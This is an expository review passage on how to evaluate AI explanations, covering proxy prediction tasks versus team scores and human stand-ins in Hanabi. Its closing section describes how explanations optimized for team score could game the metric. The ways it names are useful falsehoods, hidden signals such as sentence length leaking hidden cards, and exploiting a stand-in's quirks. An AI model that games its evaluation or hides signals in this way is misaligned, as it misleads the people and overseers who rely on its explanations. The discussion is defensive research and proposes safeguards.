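Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation with 32 students, using one model that classified movie reviews and another that predicted people's incomes. Most kinds made no clear difference. A method called LIME, which lists the features that weighed most in a decision, raised the students' accuracy on the income model by 11 percentage points (*p* = 0.01). Explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised their accuracy in the counterfactual test by about 10 points (*p* = 0.03). The students' ratings of the explanations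 did not predict whether they would answer correctly.

In the forward test, everyone who received explanations was also looking at the same examples for a second time. The design had no group that took this second look without explanations. Such a group would have shown how much of any improvement came from extra study.

People who can predict an AI's judgments well aren't guaranteed to work well with it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the same explanations in two ways. An AI judged from photographs whether fat made up more than a certain share of a meal's nutrients, and explained its judgment with either similar photographs or a list of ingredients. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's judgment. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's help.

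| | Similar photographs | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's judgment | 64% | 64% |
| Correct judgments of meals when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgments of meals when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test gave no sign that the photographs would help people catch the AI's mistakes. People also trusted the photographs more when predicting the AI, but trusted the ingredients more when judging meals. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI forces people to study the explanation, while people doing a real task can ignore it.

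The evidence against prediction tests is narrower than the title suggests, since overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations in either experiment. The second experiment also shows why the AI's own score matters. People got 74% of the meals right with explanations, 68% with only the AI's answers and 46% without the AI, while the AI alone got 75% right.

It makes sense to use both a prediction test and a team score because they measure different things. In the Minecraft experiments, the decision trees improved people's predictions but not their building times. A prediction test measures what people can work out when they pay attention to the explanation, and the team score measures how much it helps them while they are busy with something else. If people predict well but score poorly, the explanation may be too slow to use, or what they know may not help their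 score. If they score well without predicting well, something other than the explanation probably caused the gain.

Asking players questions can change how they play. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while judging meals, 8 of them preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction test. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention. Researchers could ask the questions after the last game, or ask only half the players during play and compare the two groups' scores.

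### Stand-ins for people

An experiment with hundreds of people in each group is expensive, and many researchers avoid using people. Rong and colleagues cite a review in which only about 20% of projects that evaluated explanations did so with people. Proxies for people are cheaper, but their results can be very different from those of real people.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* shows how much an imitation of people can differ from real people. The researchers trained a network to imitate people in about 235,000 Hanabi games from an online board game site, then trained an agent to score as highly as possible with that network. The agent averaged 23.19 points with the network but only 16.73 with 56 real people. It was not a bad partner, since the people included many beginners and human experts averaged just 14.54 with the same group. But its scores with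 the network greatly overestimated how well it would do with people. Two copies of the network also scored higher together than the people it imitated, averaging 19.72 points compared with 15.88 in the human games. This was partly because the network always made the move it considered most likely and so left out people's occasional slips.

Testing with many varied artificial partners doesn't solve this. Chirra and colleagues point out that partners can be varied and unfamiliar without resembling anyone the agent will meet. They therefore limited their artificial partners to bots that had learned from human games or followed human conventions.

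Language models can help check the materials because, unlike networks that only imitate moves, they can read an explanation. If a capable model reads the explanation and still can't predict the agent's moves, the explanation may leave out something important. If it predicts them equally well after reading the empty page, either that page contains useful information after all or the questions are too easy.

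Predicting how much people will gain is harder. A language model standing in for people reads every line, however tedious, and its training may already have covered the conventions. In the Hanabi experiments with written conventions, the same text raised some models' scores and lowered others', so the choice of stand-in could decide the result. Researchers can check a stand-in by running it and a modest number of people through the same five groups. If the empty page helps people but not the model, the model can't replace them in that comparison. Kulveit and colleagues argue that researchers need to know that a stand-in measures what they think it does before training anything to do well on it.

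### Training explanations to raise the score

With a stand-in that can read, researchers could let a program write thousands of explanations and keep the ones that raise the team score. The program might find clear and accurate descriptions of the agent, but training would also favor anything else that raised the score.

An explanation could raise the team's score without helping the person understand the agent. It could be a useful falsehood, like the dictionary that makes drivers brake at every junction. It could also just tell the person what to do. "Always play your newest card after a color hint" could raise the score without explaining why the agent gave the hint. In Hanabi, a program that writes explanations during the game could also reveal hidden cards. If it can see the person's hand, it might learn to write a longer sentence whenever the newest card is playable. A person who noticed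 this would score very well without understanding the agent any better.

The program could also come to rely on the stand-in's quirks, as the Hanabi agent probably relied on the quirks of the network that imitated people. The team score would then keep rising during training while the explanations became less useful to anyone else.

Using people's opinions as the reward would have a similar weakness. Siu and colleagues hope measures that predict how much people like an agent could one day guide its training. But they found these correlations in a small set of existing agents, and an agent trained to do well on such a measure might do so in ways people dislike.

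Researchers can prevent the leak by having the program write its explanation before anyone deals the cards. They can also check each statement against records of the agent's play and penalize false ones. They need to test the finished explanations with people and questions not used in training. A program trained on the same questions may have learned to supply the answers without explaining anything else about the agent.
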